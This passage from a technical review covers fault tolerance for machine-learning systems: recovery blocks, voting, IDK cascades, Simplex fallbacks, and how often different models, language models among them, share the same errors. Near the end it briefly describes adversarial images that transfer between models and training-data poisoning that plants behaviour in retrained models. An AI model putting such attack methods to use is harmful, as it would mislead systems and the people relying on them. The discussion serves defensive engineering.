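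The voting rule also mattered. When more than half of the versions had to agree, adding versions helped only up to a certain number of faults. Beyond that, too few undamaged versions remained to form a majority. Requiring only two to agree avoids this problem, but in a large group two wrong versions could easily give the same answer.

In a further calculation with 32 versions, Gujarati and colleagues varied the diversity percentage from 0 to 100. With enough diversity, even sequential execution improved on a single model. This suggests that different models could be useful on one damaged chip, where the same fault would affect every copy of a single model.

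All of these results are calculated from an assumed split between a shared part and a varying part of the network. No one had found parts that behaved this way in a real network. Gujarati and colleagues left open whether the split holds in practice and whether engineers can achieve or measure such high diversity. The concurrent case looks especially doubtful. An undamaged TIMIT model already gets 22.6 per cent of its answers wrong, and if nothing in the versions fails together, those ordinary errors must also be independent. Models trained on the same recordings are unlikely to meet that condition.

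The sequential design isn't a recovery block either, because it still votes on the outputs even though it runs one version after another. The curves therefore don't predict how much a second or third alternate would add to a recovery block.

### Backups trained together

The alternates described so far come from separate training runs. In *MEL*, Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues (2025) instead trained two small backup models together. Their method, Multi-Level Ensemble Learning, is for small data centres near users, such as those at the base of mobile phone masts, which may not have room for a full-size copy of the main model. When the main model's server fails, two other servers each run a small model, and a third combines their intermediate results into one answer. If one small model is also lost, the other can answer alone.

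Each small model consists of the first few blocks of layers from the original network, plus an output layer of its own. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

*λ*₁*L*(*h*₁) + *λ*₂*L*(*h*₂) + *λ*₁₂*L*(*h*₁₂)

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the small models, *h*₁₂ is their combination, and *L* is the loss on the training examples. The weights *λ* set how much each one's loss counts. A larger *λ*₁₂ is meant to push the small models to learn different things that are useful in combination.

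Gudipaty and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets (CIFAR-100 and Tiered-ImageNet), a set of one-second recordings of spoken commands, and text from 11,000 novels. For the images and recordings, the table gives results for pairs built from the first five blocks of EfficientNet-B0, an image network that they applied to pictures of the recordings. For the novels, they used a small language model, and the table gives its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

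| Dataset | Each small model alone | Both combined | Original model | Size of the pair relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7% and 74.3% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 37% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 63.7% and 63.6% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 41% |
| Speech Commands | 96.3% and 96.7% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 43% |
| BookCorpus (perplexity) | 28.2 and 28.0 | 27.4 | 23.5 | 112% |

On CIFAR-100, losing one of the small models lowers accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, and the better one alone retains 95.6 per cent of the pair's accuracy. The pair matches the original model's accuracy at less than half its size on CIFAR-100 and Speech Commands, but falls almost 6 points short on Tiered-ImageNet. The language pair is larger and worse than the original.

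Joint training improved results on CIFAR-100. Two small models trained jointly reached 77.7 per cent, while a single model the size of one of them reached 74.7 per cent when trained alone. When Gudipaty and colleagues trained two small models separately and then trained a layer to combine them, the combination reached 74.6 per cent. The separately trained models shared an architecture and a dataset, so their differences were presumably due mostly to chance. This suggests that retraining a model with a new random seed may add little, at least when a system merges the two models' intermediate results. A recovery block uses the second model differently, so this result does not show how well a retrained alternate would do.

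Pushing the models harder to complement each other made the pair perform worse. When the combination had five times the weight of each small model, one small model fell to 63.2 per cent by itself and the pair reached 76.3 per cent. When each small model had five times the weight of the combination, both exceeded 75 per cent by themselves and the pair reached 77.9 per cent.

Joint training is a disadvantage for a recovery block because the models are no longer independent. A programming mistake or a batch of wrong labels in the shared training run can damage both, and engineers cannot retrain one without affecting how well it works with the other. The models may still err on different inputs, perhaps more often than two separately trained ones, since they are trained to complement each other. But the accuracy figures do not show how often both are wrong on the same image. In these experiments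 the backup took over because a server had stopped responding, so its accuracy on ordinary images was the right measure. An alternate in a recovery block mostly receives images that the primary got wrong, and its accuracy on those is likely to be lower.

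## The case for voting or a simpler fallback instead of a chain

An alternate model corrects an error only if the acceptance test rejects the first output and the alternate then gets a difficult input right. Two other designs each avoid part of this requirement. Majority voting, as in N-version programming, needs no separate acceptance test. The other design falls back on something other than a trained model, such as a fixed rule, a verified controller, a safe stop or a person.

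### Voting and chains built from the same models

Afrin and Machida compared voting with recovery blocks on 10,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used three convolutional networks (BiT, ResNet and DenseNet) and two transformers (ViT and CaiT). In their recovery blocks, two convolutional networks run first, and the system delivers their answer if they agree. If they disagree, the system treats this as a rejection and runs a transformer as the alternate. The transformer runs last because it is slower. ViT takes about 8 milliseconds per image and CaiT about 12, compared with 4 for each convolutional network.

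They tried two versions of the recovery block. In the "independent" version, the transformer's answer is final. In the "dependent" version, the system takes a vote among the transformer's answer and the two earlier ones, and gives no answer if all three differ.

The dependent recovery block always gives the same output as three-way voting. It runs the transformer only when the two convolutional networks disagree, and then takes the same three-way vote. When they agree, they already have two of the three votes, so the transformer could not change the result. The measured accuracy and share of unanswered images were identical in every combination, but the time differed. With DenseNet, BiT and ViT on CIFAR-100, voting took an average of 18.2 milliseconds per image, and the dependent recovery block took 10.7.

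That saving depends on the hardware. Afrin and Machida ran everything on one graphics card, where voting took longer than the 16.2 milliseconds that the three models' separate times add up to. With a card for each model, voting could presumably finish in little more than the 8.3 milliseconds that ViT needs, whereas a chain would still wait for the convolutional networks before starting ViT. The chain's time also varies widely around its average. Judging by the single-model times, it takes about 8 milliseconds when the first two models agree and 16 when they don't. Voting may therefore be better for a system with spare processors and a tight time limit, while a chain suits a system with one processor and a limit on average load.

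A chain should also beat its best member running alone, but on CIFAR-100 it barely did. The best independent recovery block with three models was right on 91.77 per cent of images at 10.7 milliseconds, compared with 91.75 per cent at 8.3 milliseconds for ViT alone. The chain took 29 per cent longer to get two more images right out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, ViT alone scored 98.69 per cent, higher than any of the three-model systems.

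DenseNet and BiT together take 7.9 milliseconds, so the chain would have been faster than ViT only if it had called ViT on fewer than about 5 per cent of images. The chain was about as accurate as ViT, because its answer differs from ViT's only when the two convolutional networks agree with each other but not with ViT, and in those cases the pair was right almost exactly as often as ViT was. With a worse pair in front, DenseNet and ResNet, the chain got 146 fewer images right than ViT alone.

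On CIFAR-100, the chain of DenseNet, BiT and CaiT scored 88.8 per cent, 0.8 points more than BiT alone, but took about three times as long. The chain's gain over CaiT alone, which scored 85.6 per cent, was larger.

### Counting the unanswered inputs

Afrin and Machida's highest score on CIFAR-100 is a "reliability" of 95.49 per cent, for voting among ViT and all three convolutional networks. That system answers only when at least three of the four models agree, and it left 10.99 per cent of images unanswered. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the reliability must be a share of the answered images only, although the paper defines it as a share of all images. The system therefore classified 85.0 per cent of all images correctly, which is 95.49 per cent of the 89.01 per cent it answered.

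The table converts the CIFAR-100 results into numbers of images out of 10,000.

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT alone | 9,175 | 825 | 0 | 8.3 ms |
| DenseNet and BiT, then ViT (independent) | 9,177 | 823 | 0 | 10.7 ms |
| DenseNet and BiT, then ViT (dependent) | 9,000 | 643 | 357 | 10.7 ms |
| Voting among the same three | 9,000 | 643 | 357 | 18.2 ms |
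| Three convolutional networks, then ViT (independent) | 9,199 | 801 | 0 | 16.1 ms |
| Three convolutional networks, then ViT (dependent) | 8,500 | 401 | 1,099 | 15.9 ms |
| Voting among the same four | 8,500 | 401 | 1,099 | 23.5 ms |

The times leave out the unanswered images, which slightly flatters the dependent recovery blocks, since those images always go through every model.

The independent and dependent versions differ only in what they do when the vote is inconclusive. With three models, the independent version delivered ViT's answer on the 357 disputed images and was right on 177 of them. With four models, it was right on about 700 of the 1,099. Compared with using ViT alone, withholding those answers in the four-model vote avoids 424 wrong answers but leaves 1,099 images unanswered, so it is better only if a wrong answer is at least 2.6 times as bad as a missing one. For the three-model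 vote, the threshold is about 2.

Running ViT alone and withholding its least confident answers would take less computation. Afrin and Machida did not test this, so even for applications where a system can decline to answer, their results don't show that the extra models are worth running.

### "I don't know" cascades with deadlines

An "I don't know" (IDK) classifier returns a class only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and a cascade runs several of these classifiers one after another until one returns a class. *IDK Cascades* (2017) proposed this to save time, by using fast models for easy inputs and slow ones for the rest. The cascade works like a recovery block that uses each model's own confidence as the acceptance test, so it accepts a wrong answer when the model is confident enough.

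Baruah, Bate and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification*, designed cascades that guard against wrong answers and still meet a deadline. They count any wrong answer as a fault, whatever its cause, and assume that at most *F* classifiers give one on any input. The cascade runs until *F* + 1 suitable classifiers have returned a class. If they all agree, the system delivers their answer. If they disagree, or if the cascade runs out of classifiers first, a final classifier decides. Baruah and colleagues assume that this classifier always answers and is never wrong.

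Classifiers are suitable only if they can check one another. Two classifiers cannot do this if they use the same microphone, because wind could cause errors in both, or if their errors on test data are correlated. Each classifier therefore has an exclusivity set, which lists the classifiers that cannot confirm its answers.

To find the fastest order, engineers first run all the classifiers on sample inputs and record which ones return a class on each. For any set *S* of classifiers, they can then work out *P*(*S*), the probability that the set supplies the *F* + 1 answers needed. If *S*ᵢ is the set that comes before the *i*-th classifier, and *C*ᵢ is that classifier's average running time, the expected time when nothing goes wrong is

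Σ (1 − *P*(*S*ᵢ)) *C*ᵢ

In Baruah and colleagues' worked example, four classifiers take 10, 12, 20 and 280 units of time, and a fifth, final one takes 500. With *F* = 1, the first two always run, the third runs on 75 per cent of inputs, the fourth on 60 per cent and the final one on 50 per cent. The expected time is 22 + 15 + 168 + 250 = 455 units. Swapping the third and fourth raises it to 495.

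The chance that a classifier runs depends on which classifiers came before it but not on their order. The algorithm can therefore search for the shortest path through a graph of sets of classifiers instead of trying every order. For ten classifiers, that means 1,024 sets instead of more than 3.6 million orders. To meet a deadline, the algorithm deletes every set whose total worst-case running time, plus the final classifier's, exceeds the time allowed.

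The deadline then holds even if the sample inputs were unrepresentative, provided the worst-case times are correct. The case study used 95th-percentile estimates for those times, so a run could occasionally exceed them. The protection against wrong answers is less secure because it requires correct exclusivity sets and a final classifier that is never wrong. Baruah and colleagues acknowledge there may not be enough evidence to identify every pair of classifiers that fail together.

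Their case study used nine classifiers to detect a particular type of vehicle by sound, ground vibration or video. They tried various running times for the hypothetical final classifier. When it took 40 seconds, the best cascade needed 0.48 seconds on average with no protection against wrong answers, 23.9 seconds with protection against one and 39.4 seconds with protection against two. Protection against even one added so much time because the classifiers often failed to confirm each other. The expected times imply that, with this protection, the final classifier ran on about 57 per cent of inputs. The study reports running times but not how many wrong answers the cascades would have stopped.

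A fixed order wastes time when an early result already suggests which classifier could confirm it. Baruah and Burns (2025), in *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, choose the next classifier at run time from a table computed in advance. In an example they constructed to show the benefit, this cut the expected time from 74 units to 50. On the vehicle data, the saving was only 1.1 per cent.

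### Switching to a simple controller

The final component of a cascade does not have to be a classifier. Baruah and colleagues mention treating every doubtful input as a hazard, parking the car, or handing control to the driver. Such a fallback can be much easier to trust than another model.

Lui Sha built a general design called Simplex on this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008), a pairing similar to the one NASA staff had suggested for flight control. One example is the Boeing 777, whose flight-control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

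While the complex controller runs, a monitor checks where its commands would take the system. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The monitor doesn't test whether a command is correct, so a drone's learned controller may take a wasteful route as long as the drone could still brake before the nearest wall. This makes the check easier than most acceptance tests for trained models, which have to assess the answer itself.

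*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and identifies the switching logic as the main difficulty. The instructor must brake early enough to prevent a crash, but not so often that the pupil learns nothing. The paper's method computes all the states the vehicle could reach within a short time, and does so during the drive.

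Engineers traditionally had to prove beforehand that the simple controller was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks at run time can replace this proof, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Some versions, such as the one in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), also return control to the complex controller later.

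Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor and fallback protect against failures of an untrusted component. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation. Under current practice, engineers can develop the untrusted component to a less demanding standard if the monitor and fallback meet the strictest one. But the monitor must then detect every failure of that component under all operating conditions, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for a trained model. Many monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained models, so they have the same assurance problem.

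### Why perception often has no simple alternate

A controller's job is usually easier to specify than a perception system's. Engineers can write down the laws of motion and the distance to keep from a wall, but, as *Certified Control* (2021) points out, they have no such specification for perception. Without one, it is hard to build a simple alternate or write an acceptance test. Simplex can stop a car from steering into an obstacle that its sensors have found, but it offers little protection if the perception system wrongly reports an empty road.

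Using other sensors can help. *Perception Simplex* (2022) adds a safety layer that finds obstacles with a conventional algorithm and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The safety layer stops the car if it finds an obstacle that the neural network missed. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Because more distant obstacles must be taller to guarantee detection, there is a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time.

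This fallback detects that something is there but cannot tell a pedestrian from a parked van, and its only response is a full stop. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, consider stopping for every sensed object too conservative, because a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. They conclude that some tasks, such as finding pedestrians in camera images, have no solution without machine learning. The same applies to the sign classifier, because lidar might show a round plate beside the road but not the number on it.

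Sometimes a system can replace an uncertain output with a worst-case value. Fenn and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the friction between tyres and road. When the estimate is too uncertain, the system can assume the slipperiest plausible surface and leave more room for braking. This requires a value that is safe everywhere. Speed limits have no such value, because assuming 30 km/h would be cautious in a village but dangerous on a motorway. The method also fails when the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, because nothing then triggers the replacement. A driver can read signs that a rule-based fallback can't, but has to look up first, and at 80 km/h the car travels 22 metres every second.

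Fenn and colleagues describe a proposed collision-avoidance system for drones in which a lookup table takes over from neural networks wherever development has shown that the networks perform poorly. The table has to be correct to be a trustworthy fallback, so in principle it could do the whole job. The designers keep the table for safety but use the networks as the primary, mainly because they need much less memory and power.

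Despite these difficulties, researchers recommend the approach for systems that contain large models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style loop with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

### Falling back when data or servers fail

A simple fallback is easier to justify when the main model is unavailable than when its answer may be wrong. In *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) describe such a fallback at Trustly, which handles payments directly from bank accounts. A model estimates the risk that a payment is fraudulent, using data requested from the customer's bank. The bank may send corrupted data or not respond, and the model's server may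 be slow or down.

If a group of data is missing, the system uses a model trained without that group. If the server is slow or briefly unavailable, the system may retry the main model, depending on the payment and the time left. If every model service is down, a small risk model built into the main application takes over. It uses less data and memory and can run whenever the application is running.

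Polleti and colleagues measured the fallbacks by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model detects fraud without flagging legitimate payments. The largest gap between the main model and a fallback trained on less data was about 9.09 per cent. The gap for the built-in model was 58.06 per cent, but fewer than one payment in ten million reached it. Such a poor fallback is tolerable only because it runs so rarely, and its weakness would matter far more if it also had to handle every payment for which the main model gave an inconclusive score.

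Preparing a model for every combination of missing data soon becomes impractical. With three groups of data, there are six incomplete combinations in which at least one group is available. Polleti and colleagues give the general number as *N*!, which is also six for three groups, but the correct formula is 2ᴺ − 2. Four groups therefore need up to 14 fallback models, not the 24 that *N*! gives. Polleti and colleagues recommend keeping only a few, since a model that uses one group may perform as well as a model that uses two.

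The time limit also restricts the number of retries. If the customer's system waits 300 milliseconds and each attempt may take 100, three attempts by the main model leave no time for a fallback. A longer wait per attempt makes each timeout less likely but leaves less time to recover from one. Running the fallback models at the same time as the main one avoids the delay but requires running all of them on every payment. Polleti and colleagues suggest doing this only for large payments, where a missed fraud would cost the most.

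## How often a second model repeats the first one's error

An alternate's usefulness depends on *q*, the probability that it is wrong when the primary is wrong. If the acceptance test never errs, the alternate corrects a fraction 1 − *q* of the primary's errors. An exact copy of the primary has a *q* of 1 for input-specific errors, unless its output is partly random. If the two models erred independently, *q* would equal the alternate's ordinary error rate. The alternate in the first worked example has an error rate of 5 per cent, so with independent errors it could correct 380 of the 400 rejected answers. With *q* at 50 per cent, it would correct 200.

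### Why separate development does not make errors independent

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee used a mathematical model to show that two programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their model to AI systems that write and check software, and the same reasoning fits classifiers.

Imagine all the versions that a development process might produce. For programs, these come from different teams, and for models of one design they come from different training runs. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a version picked at random fails on input *x*. Two versions picked independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

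E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both models fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it makes joint failure more likely.

Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90 per cent of images and 0.91 on the other 10 per cent, perhaps those with snow on the sign. Each model then errs on 10 per cent of images overall. Out of 10,000 images, the primary gets 1,000 wrong, of which 910 are hard images and 90 are easy ones. The alternate errs on 91 per cent of the 910 and 1 per cent of the 90, or about 829 images. So *q* is about 83 per cent, and the alternate repairs 171 errors, compared with 900 if all images had been equally hard.

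A third model would do even worse, making errors on 91 per cent of the images that reach it, because nearly all of them are hard.

The formula gives an average over pairs, and the failures of a particular pair may overlap more or less. With trained models, engineers can estimate θ directly by training twenty with different seeds and counting how many fail on each image. They could also keep the two models whose failures overlap least, though they should measure the overlap again on fresh images, because the lowest overlap among many pairs is partly due to chance.

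Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from two different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability that both versions fail is

E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A fails on 19 per cent of night images and 1 per cent of day images, method B does the reverse, and half the images come from each. Both methods err 10 per cent of the time, so they would fail together on 1 per cent of images if their errors were independent. They actually fail together on only 0.19 per cent, which makes *q* 1.9 per cent.

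The covariance between two methods' errors can be negative only if different inputs are difficult for each method. Ghanem notes that it cannot be negative if both error rates rise with the same underlying difficulty. For example, snow that hides the digits on a sign makes the sign harder to read for both a neural network and a set of decision trees.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs, which students had written separately from one specification of a missile-defence task, on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

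Supporters of N-version programming, including Avižienis, disputed how far the result applied because the students had not followed the strict development rules the method calls for. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. Their result shows that engineers cannot predict the reliability of a pair of versions by multiplying their failure rates.

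Smith describes an experiment by Scott that supports both sides of this exchange. Scott also found that separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult cases. When he combined the programs in groups of three, majority voting was less reliable than the best program in the group, but a recovery block was more reliable than the best program as long as the acceptance test was more than 75 per cent reliable. Smith acknowledges that students in one class share the same training, which may make their programs more alike. But he points out that students, unlike professional programmers, have a reason not to share ideas, because they could be accused of plagiarism.

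Scott's task allowed an acceptance test simple enough to program without error, so the result applies to trained models only where a comparable test exists. But it shows that alternates can be useful even when failures are correlated.

According to Ghanem, two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, and both found many failures in common. Ghanem argues that models trained on the same public code share assumptions about what normal code looks like, as well as facing the same difficulties in the problem. He cites an analysis of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

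### Overlap between small classifiers

Machida's error counts for digits and traffic signs can be used to calculate *q* for seven alternates to the small convolutional network, which got 109 digits and 130 signs wrong. The table compares each alternate's error rate on all images with its error rate on the images the small network got wrong.

| Alternate | Digits: all images | Digits: first network's errors | Signs: all images | Signs: first network's errors |
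|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.9% | 75% | 14.8% | 88% |
| Support vector machine | 3.0% | 67% | 11.7% | 72% |
| Network without filters | 1.6% | 51% | 9.8% | 82% |
| Network with an extra convolutional layer | 0.9% | 42% | 6.2% | 74% |
| Same network, shifted image | 3.9% | 64% | 24.0% | 84% |
| Same network, rotated image | 6.9% | 70% | 21.9% | 78% |
| Same network, noisy image | 1.3% | 85% | 5.6% | 98% |

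None of these alternates comes close to making errors independently of the first network. The network with the extra layer is more accurate on digits than the first network, yet it got 46 of the 109 difficult ones wrong. If the two networks' errors had been independent, it would have got about one wrong.

The value of *q* also depends on which model runs first. With the more accurate network as the primary, the same 46 joint errors would be 52 per cent of its 89 errors instead of 42 per cent of the other network's 109. A perfect acceptance test would leave those 46 errors whichever network ran first. A high *q* can therefore result from an accurate primary, so engineers comparing pairs should also count the joint errors.

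Adding a third model gave different results on the two tasks. The network without filters misclassified 63 per cent of the 46 digits that both convolutional networks got wrong, up from 51 per cent of all the digits the first network got wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such an increase. But on the signs, the rate fell from 82 per cent of the first network's errors to 67 per cent of the 96 that both networks got wrong. Signs that are hard for a convolutional network are evidently not always hard for a network without filters. These samples are small, and another training run might change the results.

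Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if their errors differ. In *Architecture-based Software Reliability incorporating Fault Tolerant Machine Learning*, Nafreen, Bhattacharya and Fiondella trained a support vector machine, a neural network and a naive Bayes classifier (a simple statistical method) to predict from sensor readings when an aircraft engine would need maintenance. As they increased the amount of training data, the outputs of the support vector machine and the naive Bayes classifier became more strongly correlated, but this does not show that their errors became more alike. Research on language models has tried to separate agreement due to accuracy from agreement due to shared errors.

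### Overlap between language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

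When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60 per cent on Helm. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, the rates would have been 13 and 33 per cent. Some pairs agreed far more often. Two Llama models, one of which builds on a language model related to the other, agreed on 97 per cent of their joint errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An engineer who had chosen that pair because the suppliers differed would have had a fallback that was nearly a copy of the first model.

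Any wrong answer from the alternate fails to repair the error, whether or not it matches the first model's answer. An identical wrong answer may even be safer, because a test that has rejected an answer once will normally reject it again. The regressions in Kim and colleagues' appendix allow a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that the alternate is wrong when the first model is wrong. For a typical Helm pair from different companies, the two models gave the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and on 24 per cent of the questions at least one got wrong. Both were therefore wrong on 24/60, or 40 per cent, of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, *q* is 2 × 0.4 / 1.4, or about 57 per cent.

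The table shows the same calculation for pairs in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The figures are approximate because the calculation uses averages over many pairs as if they described a single pair.

| Pair of models | Error rate of each | *q* | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, average accuracy | 29% | 57% | 16% |
| Helm, higher accuracy | 15% | 61% | 9% |
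| Hugging Face, average accuracy | 54% | 75% | 41% |
| Hugging Face, higher accuracy | 48% | 74% | 35% |

On Helm, *q* rises slightly as the error rate halves, whereas it would fall with the error rate if errors were independent. In a pair of stronger models, the alternate therefore repairs about the same share of the primary's errors as in a weaker pair, or a little less. The stronger pair is still much better, because both models are wrong on far fewer questions.

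On Helm, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models of higher accuracy did so 13 or 14 points more often. On Hugging Face, the increase was about 7 points for two models from the same company, 8 for two with the same base architecture, and 5 for two of higher accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. They started from error consistency, which takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts the share expected by chance:

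*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the observed share and *c*_exp is the share for independent models of the same accuracy. A *k* of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same questions. For two models with the same error rate *f*, the formula reduces to (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*), so

*q* = *f* + *k*(1 − *f*)

Two models that each err on 10 per cent of questions and have a *k* of 0.44 would repeat half of each other's errors.

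Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, might not be enough to avoid it.

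Mistakes in the benchmarks might account for part of the trend. When an official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. If 3 per cent of the official answers are wrong, they could account for up to 7.5 per cent of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60 per cent, and up to 20 per cent for a model that scores 85 per cent.

More recent models' errors still overlap a good deal. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine suppliers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of general questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a supplier's family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. For two equally accurate models, this correlation equals *k*, so the same conversion applies. If each model erred on 10 per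 cent of the general questions, *q* would be about 58 per cent for an alternate from the same family and 51 per cent for one from another, so changing supplier would help only a little.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible way to choose a better alternate. It uses a measure based on data compression to estimate how differently the models in each of 703 pairs produce their outputs. Correlated failure beyond chance fell from 0.167 in the least diverse pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse, so even the most diverse pairs failed together more often than chance. Differences in meaning between the models' outputs barely predicted correlated failure (0.141 and 0.139).

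Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

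### When every model fails

A recovery block with several alternates fails on an input if all of its models do, and the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often that happens. Suppose there are four questions, A to D, and three models that each get two of them wrong. If the first errs on A and B, the second on A and C, and the third on B and C, each pair shares one error, but at least one model gets each question right. If they err on A and B, A and C, and A and D, each pair still shares one error, but all three get A wrong. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but the proportion of questions that all three models get wrong is zero in the first and a quarter in the second.

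Chen calls this proportion β and points out that a system that picks one of its models' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time. This limit applies to recovery blocks, votes and routers (systems that choose a model before running it). A recovery block with a perfect acceptance test would reach the limit.

In Chen's pool of 15 models, the best model was wrong on 7.7 per cent of the general questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3 per cent. The other 14 could therefore have repaired at most 57 per cent of the best model's errors. On the harder set, the best model was wrong on 15 per cent and all 15 were wrong on 3 per cent, so the others could have repaired up to 80 per cent.

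Chen then tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent, so looking only at pairs would have made a long chain of fallbacks seem safer than it was. Because there were so few problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

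Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures because, with 67 models and four options, a few are likely to guess right. When Chen gave the models a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, they all failed together on 12.7 per cent of the questions. Grading errors can make joint failures appear where there are none, since a grader that rejects an unusual but correct form of an answer may mark it wrong for every model. Chen had to correct an earlier grader that was off by 26 percentage points on one model's accuracy.

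The difference between voting and a recovery block is especially large in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A recovery block could in principle reach that figure only if its acceptance test could recognise the correct answer to a legal question.

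Chen's trained routers also achieved almost none of the available improvement, because a question's wording gave little indication of which model would be right when the leading models disagreed. A recovery block at least checks an answer before determining whether to call another model.

### Inputs designed to fool a model

All of these measurements use ordinary inputs rather than adversarial ones, which someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model err. In one case Machida mentions, changing one pixel in an image of a red traffic light made a model classify it as green with over 90 per cent confidence.

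An image altered to fool one network often fools another, which is called transfer. Researchers have known since 2013 that this can happen even when the second network has a different architecture or was trained on different images. An attacker can therefore prepare the image using a publicly available model and use it against a system whose weights are secret. Ghanem associates transfer with shared lineage, as when two models were adapted from the same base, trained to imitate the same larger model, or built on the same family of architectures.

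Because attacks can transfer between models, a *q* measured on ordinary test images is unreliable under attack. Two models might repeat only 40 per cent of each other's errors on ordinary images, but an attacker who knows or can guess both models can keep adjusting an image until it fools both. The measured *q* doesn't predict how often this will happen, because the test images weren't chosen to fool either model.

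Attackers can also poison training data, and Ghanem cites research showing that this is practical at modest cost for the large web datasets behind many models. A model retrained on the same data would learn the same planted behaviour, and a model of a different design could learn it too. Training the alternate on data from another source would give more protection than changing its architecture.

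Running a copy of the first model on a changed input may occasionally work better against an attack than using a second model. Machida notes that a small change can turn a wrong answer into a right one when the input is close to the border between two classes. If the attack depends on exact pixel values, shifting or blurring the image might undo it. An attacker who expects the shift can design an image that still fools the model afterward, so this method works best against attacks prepared without knowledge of the system.

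### Copies against independently trained models

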